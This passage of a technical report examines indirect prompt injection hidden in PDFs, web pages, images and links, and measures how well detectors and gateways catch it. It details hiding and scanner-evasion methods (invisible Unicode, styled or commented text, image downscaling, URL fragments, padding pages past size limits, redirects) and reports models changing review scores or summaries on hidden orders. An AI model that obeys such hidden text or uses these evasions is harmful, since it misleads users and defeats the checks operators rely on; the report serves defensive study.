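Liu and Ming tested whether these differences affect answers by sending documents to seven commercial services through their developer interfaces in March 2026. The documents contained hidden claims that were false but harmless, and the prompts asked for a summary or a specific fact. A technique counted as successful if the model presented the false version as the document's content in at least one of ten attempts. Between 12 and 21 of the 25 techniques worked on each service. This threshold is low, but most of the techniques that met it worked in at least eight of the ten attempts. The same documents without the tricks produced no false answers in 1,260 runs.

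The software that prepares the document seems to matter more than the model. Three Claude models of different sizes were vulnerable to the same 15 techniques. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

A short test of Gemini 3 can miss attacks that work in longer documents. Twelve techniques worked through its developer interface and none in its web chat, probably because the chat processed the pages as images. The researchers then added harmless pages before the attack. The attacks still failed in the chat at 80 pages, but 21 techniques worked at 120 pages, which suggests that the chat had switched to text extraction, though the user was not notified of the change.

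### Comments and styles in web pages

Web pages and Markdown files can also contain text that a browser doesn't display. The browser skips HTML comments, which are notes for whoever edits the page. Styles can hide ordinary text by turning off its display, making it transparent or placing it thousands of pixels off the screen.

The extraction method determines which hidden text reaches the model. The raw source contains all of it. A converter that strips out HTML tags will normally drop comments but keep text hidden only by styling. A converter that loads the page in a real browser and extracts the displayed text can remove elements marked as not displayed, though it may keep transparent or off-screen text. A screenshot leaves out all hidden text. If the gateway scans a cleaned version of a page and an agent then receives the source, the agent may read instructions that were never scanned.

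Programmers' tools often give the model a document's source text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that most agents on GitHub, the code-sharing site, receive raw Markdown, including comments that the site hides from the project's maintainers. GitHub removes inline styles, but package registries and code editors that display the same file may apply them, so a passage can be visible in one place and hidden in another.

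Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, hid a comment in a Skill, a file that tells an agent how to do a particular job. The user asked only for help formatting code, but both models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, proposed actions specified in the comment, such as listing the machine's secret settings. After the researchers added blocks on sensitive actions and a warning that Skills are untrusted, neither model proposed the actions in the comment, and both pointed out the suspicious text. The paper reports only whether the attack worked in each condition, not how often.

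### Invisible characters, metadata and image descriptions

Some characters take up no space on the screen. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) includes an attack that puts two of them, the zero-width space and the zero-width non-joiner, between the letters of an instruction. These characters don't hide the letters, but they split up the words, so a program searching the text for a forbidden phrase can miss it. OCR on the page still returns the words intact.

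Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, also has a set of tag characters that mirror the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Most programs don't display them, so an entire sentence written in them can be invisible even in a plain text file, which has no colours or fonts to manipulate. Text extraction generally preserves tag characters, but OCR does not detect them. Whether a model can interpret them depends on how it divides characters into tokens and on its training.

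Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, and the Scottish flag emoji contains tag characters. A gateway can instead remove invisible characters only from the copy it gives the detector, and treat a long run of tag characters as suspicious in itself.

Anyone can view a document's metadata and image descriptions, but few people do. Alt text, for example, describes an image for people who can't see it, so someone using a screen reader may hear text that a sighted colleague doesn't know is there. Some extractors put metadata and alt text in the main text, while others return them separately or drop them. A picture of the page contains neither. An application that scans only the body of a document and then adds the title and author to the prompt can miss instructions hidden in those two fields.

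### Words inside pictures

A person can read the words in a photograph, screenshot or scan, but software needs OCR or a model that accepts images to recover them. An instruction that the user could have spotted can therefore pass a scanner that reads only text.

Murray found that the OCR program Tesseract could read text that people would miss because it was one shade away from its white background. A vision model might read such text too, so giving the model a picture of the page does not guarantee that it reads only what the user can see.

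Resizing can also make what the model receives differ from what a person sees. AI services often shrink large images before the model processes them. If a program reduces a picture from 4,000 pixels square to 1,000 by keeping one pixel in each block of 16, the result depends on only a sixteenth of the original. Someone who knows which pixels are kept can change them so that words appear in the small version, while a person viewing the full-size image mostly sees the other fifteen-sixteenths. Resizing methods that average several pixels make this harder but not impossible. OCR on the original upload can miss these words, so the scanner needs to inspect the image after it has been resized to the same size, and by the same method, as the model's copy.

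### What hidden prompts did to paper reviews

Researchers now test hidden instructions mainly on academic peer review, because authors have a motive to plant them and reviewers give numerical scores that can be compared. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed every paper with no hidden instruction, with a hidden sentence asking for high scores, and with one asking for low scores.

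Of the human reviewers' ratings, 43% were borderline accept or better. GPT-5-mini gave such ratings to 54% of papers without an injection, 100% with the favourable sentence and 0% with the hostile one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 94%, 100% and 0%. Many models accepted nearly every paper without an injection, so the hostile sentence gives a clearer measure of the effect. Three open models hardly reacted to the injections, but in 56% to 70% of cases they also gave scores that didn't exist on the review form, so they may have seemed resistant only because they follow instructions poorly.

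In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) took 484 papers accepted at the ICML conference and hid an instruction to reject the paper in white text on each first page. They wrote the instruction in English and machine-translated it into three other languages. A Llama 3 model then scored each version of each paper out of 10.

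| Language of the hidden text | Average change in score | Papers that went from accept to a lower verdict |
|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 52.3% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 51.9% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 18.4% |

The Arabic text had little effect on the average, but it changed the verdict on 37% of papers, in both directions. Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model's training in following instructions was weaker in Arabic. A poor translation or trouble extracting right-to-left text could also explain the result, and the study used only one model.

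Google's experience is another reason not to treat language as protection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that translating English attacks into German, Spanish, French or Chinese made 74% of them less successful against Gemini 2.0. But some that had worked poorly in English became more successful, most of all in Chinese.

Newer models vary widely in how they respond to hidden instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used an altered font to hide a demand for praise in 898 papers and tested 12 models. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the injection raised 76% of Gemini 3 Flash's scores and brought 71% to at least 8. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 9.5% and 1.8%. But GPT-5.4 was the most exposed service in Liu and Ming's experiment, where the hidden text made factual claims rather than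 giving orders. A model may have learned to disregard crude commands but still accept false information, such as a wrong delivery date in a quotation.

Position and wording also matter, though not consistently. Xiong and colleagues had more success with instructions near the top of a document, whereas Li and colleagues found the bottom most effective for Gemini 3 Flash, with 91% of scores rising. Scanning only the first pages could therefore miss effective instructions. Changing the wording had a larger effect than changing the position. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a prompt found in real papers on two manuscripts and found no clear benefit, partly because the model already rated both at 8 or above.

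Review scores don't capture all of the influence that injected text has on automated review systems. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) added manipulations to 50 rejected papers and tested several of these systems. The injected text strongly affected the reviews that all of them wrote, even though some systems' average scores hardly changed.

### Instructions in plain view

An instruction does not need to be hidden to affect a model. Keuper inserted the sentences directly before the extracted text of each paper, so the large changes in score came from ordinary words in the model's input. The model would have received the same words if they had been visible on the page. Hiding them only makes a person less likely to notice them, and few people read every line of a long document. A supplier could put an instruction to the assistant in the visible small print on page 30 of a price quotation. The taxonomy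 in *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) includes both visible and hidden instructions.

Hidden text does not prove an attack. Searchable scans contain invisible text, and some people hide instructions to catch misuse of AI. Murray found a paper whose hidden text asked any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase, so that the authors could tell whether a reviewer had used AI. *IntraGuard* (2026) describes a similar defence for conference committees. They can attach hidden ActualText to blank spaces in the papers they send out, to deter reviewers from handing the work to a chatbot. A detector that flags such a paper has correctly found a hidden instruction, but someone still has to work out who put it there and why.

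## How well hidden instructions are detected

To find instructions hidden in a document, such as a supplier's quotation, a program can check whether any text is worded as an instruction to the model and whether a person looking at the page could see it. Some detectors test only the wording, by classifying the extracted text. Others compare that text with the rendered page, or search the file for drawing commands that hide text.

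Recall is the share of injected files that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that really contain an injection, so it falls when injections are rare even if the detector stays the same. The F1 score combines precision and recall in a number from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

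Researchers often use test sets in which a third or half of the files contain injections. A detector can achieve an excellent F1 on such a set and still have a false-positive rate far too high for an office where nearly every upload is harmless.

### Classifying the extracted text

Most freely available injection classifiers are small language models trained further on labelled examples of injections and harmless text. The gateway splits the extracted text into passages short enough for the classifier, gets a score for each, usually between 0 and 1, and compares the highest score with a threshold, often 0.5.

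Some setups do not split documents into pieces before screening them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen released detectors. When run as documented, most of them ignore everything beyond a limit of 512 to 2,048 tokens, which is a few pages at most, so they would miss an instruction on page 30 of a quotation.

The classifier also has no information about how the text looked. Murray notes that this causes false alarms, for example on the PhantomLint paper, which quotes many prompts in plain view. But it also means the classifier can detect an instruction in visible small print, which a detector that looks only for concealment would miss.

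### Comparing the text with the rendered page

PhantomLint, Murray's tool, tests for both properties. It goes through a PDF or web page one block of text at a time:

1. It compares each run of words with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, using a small model that measures similarity of meaning. If nothing is close, it moves on to the next block.
2. If something is close, it finds the smallest rectangle of the page that the block occupies, draws that rectangle as an image and runs OCR on it.
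3. It removes from the block every word that OCR also found. Any remaining words are in the file but not in the picture.
4. It reports a hidden prompt where the remaining words overlap with the suspicious ones.

The rectangle has to be small, because a larger one could include a visible copy of the same words and make the hidden copy seem visible. Before extracting text, PhantomLint also enlarges the PDF's page boundaries and turns on every layer, so that it doesn't miss text outside the original boundaries or in layers that were switched off. It blurs low-contrast areas before OCR so that near-white letters don't count as visible.

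PhantomLint's comparison doesn't depend on how the author hid the text. Murray made 26 test documents covering nine hiding methods, and PhantomLint found the prompt in all of them. The altered font was an easy case because it drew every character as a blank. Xiong and colleagues' fonts displayed plausible words instead. PhantomLint should still detect the mismatch between the displayed and stored text, but Murray did not test such fonts.

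Murray then collected 119 real documents containing prompts, mostly CVs and research papers. The prompt was hidden in 113 and visible in 6. PhantomLint flagged all 113 and none of the 6. However, Murray had found most of these documents by searching Google for typical phrases, and PhantomLint's own list contains similar ones. The result shows that the comparison works once the phrase list has picked out the right text, but it is little evidence that PhantomLint can detect unusual wording. The extra algebra problem in Howard's quiz, for example, resembles nothing on the list and might never reach OCR.

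To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on all 3,257 papers accepted at the ICML 2025 conference. It wrongly flagged three (0.092%). OCR had misread letters from outside the English alphabet in two of them and deliberately tiny print in the third. On a 2021 laptop, the tool took an average of 68 seconds per paper, and 44 seconds for each of the 119 real documents, many of which were only one or two pages long. That is acceptable for a conference checking submissions overnight, but slow for an employee waiting for a summary.

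### Combining the file's structure with its text

Thienpreecha and Subramanian examined PDFs before text extraction, which discards the coordinates, colours and rendering modes that can expose hidden text. Their CrackedPDFs benchmark contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents, such as memos, invoices, forms and course handouts. Of the PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction and the other 19,548 are harmless.

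The harmless files include matched confounders, which are benign variants of the same base documents as the injected files. Without them, a detector could score well by flagging any modified file or by learning which templates tend to contain attacks. The hybrid detector receives the extracted text along with counts of structural features such as text outside the page, invisible text, white text and very small fonts.

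Thienpreecha and Subramanian guarded against misleading scores by keeping all variants of a base document in the same split, so that the detector was never tested on a variant of a document it had trained on. They also retrained the detector with randomly shuffled labels. A high score after shuffling would have indicated a flaw in the evaluation, but F1 fell to 0.500 and the detector ranked injected files above harmless ones no better than chance.

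The test set had 973 injected and 1,946 harmless files. The hybrid detector caught 971 of the injected files and raised 78 false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.926, a recall of 0.998 and an F1 of 0.960. Two models that used only the structural counts reached F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651, and a set of fixed rules reached 0.623. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, received only the extracted text and had a recall of 0.252.

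A simple model that weighs words by how distinctive they are outperformed the hybrid detector, making no errors on the test set, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian rejected the result. Their generator had wrapped every hidden instruction in a fixed marker so that they could check that the injection had worked. They found that the words the simple model relied on most included pieces of that marker and other phrases peculiar to the generator. The model had learned to recognise text specific to the benchmark, which no real attacker would use. They had removed these markers from the text given to the hybrid detector, and an audit found none left.

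Some doubt also remains about the hybrid. Structure alone never scored above 0.651, so much of the hybrid's advantage must come from the text, and splitting by base document does not by itself prevent the same hidden message from appearing in both the training and test files.

In further tests, the detector was trained without one family of attacks and then tested on it. When the hidden message was an acrostic, spelled out by the first letters of successive words or lines, the detector scored the injected file above its matched confounder in only 42.4% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. For attacks using microscopic characters, it ranked every pair correctly but still had a low F1, because scores can be in the right order within each pair without one fixed threshold separating all the files.

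The benchmark covers only synthetic one-page PDFs from a known generator. It includes no scanned documents and no attackers who study the detector and adapt to it. Good scores on the benchmark show that common ways of hiding text leave evidence in a file that a detector can use, at least when the detector has trained on examples of them.

### What the error rates mean for 100,000 uploads

A third of the CrackedPDFs test files contained injections. The share is presumably far smaller in a company's daily uploads, so a detector with the same error rates would produce a higher proportion of false alarms among its alerts there.

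The published figures show that nearly all the hybrid detector's false alarms were on confounders, and almost none were on the 973 unmodified harmless files. On the full test set, the detector made 80 errors, of which 78 were false alarms and 2 were misses. On a subset with just the 973 injected files and their 973 confounders, it was 95.9% accurate, which also means about 80 errors.

If a company receives 100,000 uploads and 100 of them contain an injection, the number of false alarms depends on how many of the 99,900 harmless files resemble confounders. In the test set, half of the harmless files did.

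| | Half resemble confounders | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| Such files | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| False alarms | 49,950 × 78 ÷ 973 ≈ 4,004 | 9,990 × 78 ÷ 973 ≈ 801 |
| Injections caught | 100 × 971 ÷ 973 ≈ 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Precision | 99.8 ÷ (99.8 + 4,004) ≈ 2.4% | 99.8 ÷ (99.8 + 801) ≈ 11% |

With the test set's mix, only one alert in 41 is real, and reviewing them all at two minutes each takes about 137 hours. In the more favourable case, one in nine is real and the review takes 30 hours. Nobody has measured what share of ordinary business files would act as confounders for this detector, so an operator would have to test it on the company's own documents.

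For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.1%. PhantomLint's rate on conference papers is close to that, and would produce about 92 false alarms, for a precision of 52% if it also caught all 100 injections. But at 68 seconds per file, checking 100,000 uploads would take 79 days on Murray's laptop. Running it only on the 4,104 files that the hybrid detector flags would take a little over three days, although the two detectors might misclassify some of the same files.

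*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in web traffic. The study collected about 1.09 million distinct pages flagged in the browser agent of the AI company Perplexity, either by its classifier or by simple text patterns. Three large models then voted twice each on every page, and only 5.3% of the pages got the four votes out of six needed to count as a real injection. The patterns were deliberately broad, so this figure doesn't measure the classifier's precision, but it shows how much harmless text a first filter can flag.

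### Classifiers on unfamiliar text

Liu tested whether a classifier's score on one benchmark predicts its performance elsewhere. Two of the three test sets came from simulated agents, one handling tasks such as email and banking (AgentDojo) and the other doing customer service (τ-bench). Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls without running a model to get outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. The third set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

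For each detector, Liu chose the threshold at which it flagged 1% of the harmless items. These are some of the recall figures at that setting:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

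PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA, which explains its result on that benchmark. The data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text differed in form from the training data. A classifier trained on chat messages may therefore perform badly on the text of a converted PDF, so an operator should test it on the output of the gateway's own extractor.

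False alarms also depend on the form of the text. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Because an agent's task may involve several outputs and one alert can stop it, the detector would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password update that the user had requested. Stripping the markup from software documentation lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate on it from 24.6% to 5.6%. This is easy to do, but after similar cleaning of the AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard still caught only 3% of the attacks at the 1% setting.

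A company that often handles documents about security may find that a detector blocks many harmless ones. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 0.988 on held-out examples but blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that mentioned subjects such as security or system instructions. Raising the threshold could not fix this, because most of the wrongly blocked prompts scored above 0.9. None of their three classifiers had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while blocking no more than 10% of these prompts. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on look-alikes that the researchers had written, but left many on the public prompts.

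Keyword rules were no better. Shire and Kim's rules caught only 3.5% of the injections in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of a larger set of harmless security-related prompts. If the supplier in the running example sells firewalls, its brochure could easily trigger more rules than a rival's carefully worded attack.

Two detectors with the same underlying design can fail in opposite ways. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI detector flagged 4.2% of harmless texts but caught only 8% of indirect injections, while a Deepset detector caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. When a general-purpose model acts as the judge, the results depend on how its instructions are worded. Across four wordings, detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and false positives from 1.4% to 18.9%.

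Adding matched harmless examples to the training data can reduce false alarms. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They found that a classifier could score very well on the usual test using only the position and length of the text. They then trained probes with matched harmless examples, much like the confounders in CrackedPDFs. Across six models, false alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on harmless text formatted like an injection. With the threshold set on normal traffic, the median probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent. In applications absent from the training data, false alarms stayed low but detection varied with the model and the threshold.

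### Injections from real websites

Researchers wrote most of the attacks in these tests. Chen and colleagues, however, built their benchmark mainly from injections that Perplexity's agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection unchanged, rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy, and made a clean copy of the page for comparison, which produced 38,675 pairs.

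GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the sixteen general models that Chen and colleagues tested, about 0.91, but it flagged 14–15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5% but missed more attacks. A much smaller detector that the researchers trained on pairs from the benchmark did better than either, with an F1 of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 1.35% on raw HTML. It was less accurate on Markdown, where it flagged 7.4% of clean pages. They estimate that the detector costs $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models. Liu's results suggest some caution about the detector's scores, since it was trained on pages built in the same way as the test pages.

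A model can follow an injection that it flags in a separate test. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify a page and, separately, to carry out a user's task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, it had flagged the same injection when classifying the page. A separate screening step may therefore catch injections that the same model would follow during a task.

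### Attackers who adapt

All the recall figures so far come from fixed attacks. A determined attacker can test an instruction and rewrite it if it fails, so these figures are best read as upper limits.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), automated attacks that received the detector's score after every attempt succeeded more than 90% of the time against systems protected by ProtectAI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. Human competitors did at least as well. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight indirect-injection defences it examined.

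The supplier in the running example would not normally see the gateway's score, but anyone can download the open classifiers and practise on them privately, or open an account with a commercial scanner. Operators can at least avoid helping attackers further by leaving scores out of error messages and limiting repeated uploads of slightly altered files.

Chen and colleagues also tested injections from live websites against agents. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. When a program could revise each injection up to 64 times using feedback from the agent, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for five other models. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 were not among the seven models tested.

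Revised attacks succeeded much more often when they aimed only to alter the answer than when the agent had to change something, such as a file or a message. The success rates were 41% and 8% for Sonnet 5, and 81% and 29% for GPT-5.5. A supplier who wants the summary to call its offer the cheapest only needs to alter the answer. The earlier results for GPT-5.4 fit this pattern, since the model mostly ignored hidden demands for praise but repeated hidden false claims.

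### How well models resist on their own

A model may still ignore a hidden instruction that a detector misses. Developers now train models to ignore such instructions and publish test results, but their tests differ too much to rank the models directly.

In October, OpenAI published a score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol's defense against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model scored 99.99% against direct attacks. The 2.87% shortfall on indirect injection is small for one test, but an email assistant may read thousands of untrusted messages.

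The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for Claude Opus 5 from the system card Anthropic published with the model. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, the attack success rate was 3.7% for the model alone and zero when Anthropic added a scan of incoming data and a separate block on dangerous actions. Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but it can't rule out a true rate of around 2%. In September 2026, Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

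An attack's success can depend more on the number of attempts and the setting than on which model is used. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by then. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, because if every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts.

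Training a model on more attacks does not always make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the successful attacks found by each of two automated tools. Unfamiliar attacks could hijack the model trained on one tool's 7,132 attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with at most 11 for the model trained on the other tool's 4,282. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it thousands of times.

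Rewarding the attack tool for new kinds of attack and training the model to check each action against the user's request improved the results. On a standard test, ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks.

### How far to rely on a detector

Screening is useful even with an imperfect detector. Many attackers put one fixed text on a page or in a document and wait for an assistant to read it, and a well-matched classifier catches most such texts with little computation. Screening also records who sent what, which helps when the same supplier tries again. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 both improved when it added safeguards around the model, though neither set isolates the effect of the scan.

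A detector is a poor choice as the only barrier between a stranger's document and something valuable, because the sender chooses the wording and can keep trying. Every detector Liu tested missed whole classes of attack outside its training data. Instructions unrelated to the user's task were the hardest to detect. Apart from PIGuard, which had been trained on that benchmark, no detector caught more than 39% of them.

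A check in ordinary program code can succeed where a model fails. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence configurations guarding secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks on the one successful defence, a filter in the application's code that checked each response before the user received it. The researchers had planted the secrets, which made them easier for a program to look for, whereas no comparable filter can recognise every unfairly favourable summary of a price quotation.

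*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that lasting defences use properties that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. A supplier can reword an instruction hidden in a price quotation, but the quotation still comes from outside the company. An application can therefore block outside documents from triggering emails or changes to payment details, regardless of the score a detector gives them.

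The response to an alert matters as much as the threshold. Discarding every flagged document also discards the information the user needed. Under one attack that Help Net Security describes, PromptGuard blocked most attempts, but the agent behind it completed only 16% of its real tasks. For the supplier's quotation, the gateway could instead show the employee the flagged passage, or let the assistant summarise the file with its tools switched off. A precision of 11% is tolerable if each alert takes ten seconds of the employee's time, but people will soon ask for the scanner to be turned off if alerts block genuine quotations.

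## How a gateway checks a link and the page behind it

The link to the supplier's product page contains only an address. The gateway has to request the page to check what the assistant would read there, and the supplier's server can send a different version a minute later.

A full check has eight steps. The gateway finds the URLs in the request, puts each into a standard form, compares its hostname with lists of permitted and forbidden domains, and looks up its reputation. It then fetches the page, extracts the text, scans it and decides what to do with the request. NeuralTrust's URL analyser, the companion to its document scanner, does most of this before the model call, though its documented steps do not include a reputation lookup. It looks for URLs in the prompt, tool arguments and structured fields, filters them by domain, and fetches the remaining pages in parallel. It then runs the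 document scanner's detectors on each page, and the administrator can choose from the same responses as for documents.

### Finding the address and reading it correctly

A search for "https://" can miss links that aren't obvious. In a PDF or web page, the words "our terms" can link to an address that doesn't appear in the extracted text, so a document scanner has to pass on link targets as well as text. People also type addresses without "https://", and a model with a browsing tool will usually work out the intended address.

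Normalising a URL means removing differences in spelling that don't affect where it leads, such as capital letters in the hostname or percent codes that stand for ordinary characters. The gateway also has to identify the part that determines the destination. In `https://supplier.example@other.example/`, `supplier.example` is only a username, and the request goes to `other.example`. The address `supplier.example.other.example` belongs to the owner of `other.example`. A rule that only checks whether the permitted name `supplier.example` appears somewhere in the URL would accept both.

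Language models are easy to fool this way. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept the domains of known malicious sites and added reassuring phrases to the rest of the URL, such as "videos-picked-just-for-you" in front of the domain. Twelve models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of these URLs, even though their instructions warned of possible attacks. The rates are high partly because the researchers had reworked any set of disguises that fooled a model less than 10% of the time. The models are also old (GPT-4o is among the strongest).

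Kong and colleagues also trained a small separate model on 280 labelled URLs. In most scenarios it accepted at most 14% of the malicious URLs, compared with at least 94% before training. In the music scenario it still accepted 61%. These figures cover only malicious URLs, so a filter that refused every URL would score 0%. The malicious sites came from public blocklists, so checking each domain against those lists should have caught them without a model.

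Sometimes the attack is in the URL itself. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a technique called HashJack, which puts instructions after the # sign in a legitimate URL. Browsers don't send that part to the server, so a scanner that fetches the link gets the ordinary page and finds nothing wrong. Software that normalises URLs often drops the part after the # because it doesn't change the destination, so the injection classifier should also read the original URL.

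### Skipped domains and blocked domains

Administrators can give NeuralTrust's analyser an allowlist, a denylist or both, and the denylist takes precedence. According to the section on domain filtering, if the allowlist has any entries, the analyser fetches and scans only pages on the listed domains and skips all others. According to an earlier passage on the same page, the deployment's default decides what happens to a URL outside both lists. In NeuralTrust's page on the plugin version, "skipped" applies even to blocked domains, which the plugin also marks as not allowed.

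The wording matters because blocking a URL stops the request, while skipping it may only mean that the scanner doesn't check it. Suppose the company's allowlist contains its own wiki and two documentation sites. The supplier's link leads to a different site, so the analyser skips it and forwards the request, and the assistant's browsing tool opens the page. The gateway has then scanned only pages from sites the company already trusts. The log contains no detection for the supplier's page, so an administrator could easily assume it was scanned and found safe.

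NeuralTrust recommends combining a narrow allowlist with scanning, so that the gateway fetches only trusted sites and still detects tampering on them. This is sensible if another component blocks all other domains. Otherwise, the allowlist limits only which pages are scanned, and the assistant can still read any page. An operator can test this by putting a harmless page with a known test injection on an unlisted domain and asking the assistant to summarise it. If the result is a summary rather than a 403 error, the gateway didn't block the request.

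### What a site's reputation can tell

A reputation service checks an address against records of hosts reported for phishing or malware, usually within a fraction of a second and without contacting the site. It may also flag a lookalike domain, such as one with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, or a domain registered last week. A recent registration is weak evidence on its own, because a new supplier or product may also have a new domain.

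A page that went online this morning has no record at all. A long good record doesn't settle the matter either, because on many reputable sites strangers can write part of the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion crawled URLs for known injection phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections:

| Who placed the text | Share of injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 80.6% | 7,491 |
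| Contributors of hosted content, such as job postings | 17.6% | 2,058 |
| Users, for example in comments | 1.8% | 127 |

Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, but some categories, including job listings and shopping, had elevated rates even among popular sites. A supplier who sells through a large marketplace could put an instruction in a product description, and a reputation lookup would still return the marketplace's good record.

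A site whose operator adds injections isn't necessarily malicious in the usual sense. In a larger set that included two other sources, about 4,100 of 15,387 injections were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text from AI crawlers. There is no reason for a list of malware hosts to include a site like that.

A list of pages with known injections could still be useful, because these pages change slowly. Among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. The wording also repeats, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all cases. The list would catch careless attackers, who are the majority, but not one who writes a new page for a single victim.

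### Pages that the scanner reads only in part

NeuralTrust's analyser fetches several links at the same time, so a prompt with ten links takes about as long as its slowest page. When one page triggers a detector, the analyser cancels the remaining downloads. This is harmless if the policy is to block, since the whole request fails anyway. If the policy is only to log, the request continues, and the unscanned pages may reach the model. An attacker could exploit this with two links, one to a fast page with an obvious injection and one to a slower page with the injection meant for the model. Operators who use the logging mode should test whether a detection still cancels the other downloads.

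By default, the analyser truncates pages longer than 5 MB (1 MB in the plugin version) and scans only what remains. Few ordinary pages contain that much text, but an attacker can easily pad one past the limit. For example, the supplier's page might begin with a 5 MB HTML comment, followed by the product description and an instruction to the assistant. The scanner would read only the comment. If the assistant's browsing tool downloads the whole page and strips comments before truncating it, the instruction ends up near the top of what the model reads. To prevent this, the gateway can refuse oversized pages or make sure the model receives only the truncated copy.

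Redirects can defeat a check that covers only the first address. Many trusted sites have a page that forwards visitors to any address given in its URL, for instance after a login or to count clicks. A link to such a page has a permitted hostname, but the content comes from another address. An injection can work just as well after redirects. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a small Qwen model leaked data in 88% of runs when the malicious page was at the original address and in 89% when it was behind a chain of redirects. The gateway therefore has to apply its domain lists to every address in the chain, which a later section covers.

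Scripts cause a more common gap. A simple download returns the page's source, but many sites send an almost empty page that scripts fill in once it reaches the browser. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages in October 2026, each once with a simple download and once with a real browser. The servers answered 60.2% of the simple downloads with status code 200, which means success. Automatic labels marked 20.9% of these responses as lacking the page's main content, though a closer review of a sample suggested a somewhat lower share. Most often, scripts had not yet filled in the content. Other responses were bot checks, refusals or error pages.

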